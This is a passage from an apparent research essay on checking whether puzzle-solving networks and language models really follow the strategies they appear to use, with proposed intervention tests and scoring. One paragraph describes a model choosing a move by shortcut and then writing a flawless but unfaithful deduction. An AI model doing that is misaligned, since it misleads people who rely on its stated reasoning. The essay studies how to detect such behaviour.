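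A better test is whether puzzles that need longer deductions take more steps. In *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026), another kind of Sudoku network took longer on boards with longer chains of deductions (correlation 0.85), as we'd expect if it worked through the deductions in order. But solving copies of a puzzle with the digits renamed improved its results, mostly on the boards with the longest chains, so its method depends partly on which digit is which. In TRM, by contrast, the puzzles that remained unsolved after 512 steps had slightly lower difficulty ratings than the others. The networks differ, and difficulty ratings aren't the same as chain lengths, so it would be worth measuring chain length directly for HRM and TRM.

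None of this excludes a partly systematic search that often gets stuck, so "guessing" is probably too strong a word for what HRM does.

### Players that write out their reasoning

A language model can write down its strategy before it moves, which seems to make the search unnecessary. Li, Wang and Zhang (2023) tried this with Minesweeper in *Assessing Logical Puzzle Solving in Large Language Models*. In Minesweeper, a player locates hidden mines using numbers showing how many mines are next to a cell. They used 5-by-5 boards with four mines and asked the models to explain their moves.

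GPT-4, the strongest model Li and colleagues tested, solved none of its ten boards, while a person solved 89 out of 100. In a sample of GPT-4's responses, 84% to 88% of the moves were valid, depending on the board format, but only 12% to 26% of the explanations were accurate and coherent. With one format, 95.6% of the sampled moves from the older GPT-3.5-instruct were valid, but none of its explanations were coherent. These models are far behind current ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but they still show that a model can make a valid move and give an explanation that doesn't support it.

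The opposite case is harder to detect. A model could choose a move by a shortcut and then write a flawless deduction that leads to the same move. Careful reading wouldn't expose this, because the text contains no mistake. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes reading by hand as subjective and likely to miss subtle or distributed patterns, and replaces it with an automatic method that sorts a model's reasoning steps into types. Such a method can list the steps more completely, but we'd still need to intervene on a written step to find out whether it affects the move.

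Written reasoning makes that intervention easier. Suppose a language model plays the familiar board and writes that the source is $B \multimap C$ and $B \multimap E$, and the sink is $D \multimap E$ and $B \multimap E$. We change the written sink to $D \multimap C$ and $B \multimap C$, then let the model continue. If it concludes that $B \multimap C$ is the bridge and opens $B \multimap E$, the written sink affected its move. The sink is in the text, so we don't need to locate it with a flexible map, which might produce a sink that isn't there.

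If the model still opens $B \multimap C$, it may have chosen the move before writing anything, or it may have checked the board again and detected the mistake, as a careful reasoner should. Hiding the board after the model has written down the source and sink would help to tell which happened. But the model's internal activity from earlier in the text could still carry the original facts, so a stricter version would give only the edited text to a fresh run.

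### Reporting a partial match

Clift and colleagues' lenient test asks to what degree reasoning governs an agent's behaviour, which calls for more than a yes or no. Three measurements would cover most of what we want to know:

- the share of the agent's decisions that the strategy predicts
- the share of the strategy's variables that the researchers found in the network
- the share of interventions on those variables that had the predicted effect

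The first needs a comparison with the best rival rule, since most decisions in bridge BoxWorld are easy. If the strategy predicts a share $D$ of the agent's choices and the rival predicts $D_0$, a fairer score is

$$\frac{D - D_0}{1 - D_0}$$

For example, if a strategy predicts 96% of choices and a shortcut predicts 94%, the strategy scores only 0.33. Counting only the boards where the strategy and the shortcut predict different choices would be better still.

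The second depends on how finely we divide the strategy. We could count the source, the sink and the bridge as three variables, but we could also count each box in each pair as a variable. Researchers should therefore fix the list of variables before they search, and compare the trained network with an untrained copy.

For the third, researchers should count only swaps that ought to change the move, and follow the successful ones with ablations.

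Averaging the three scores would be a mistake. HRM would score well on the second if a readable variable counted as found, but badly on the third, and an average would hide that contrast, which is the most useful part of the result. The Sokoban agent differs in that edits to its path channels usually redirect it, but its choice of which box to push next remains unexplained.

A report should also include the method's success rate on planted strategies. If the method finds 90% of planted variables, failing to find any of the three would be real evidence against source and sink. At 20%, the same failure would mostly be a reason to try a better method.
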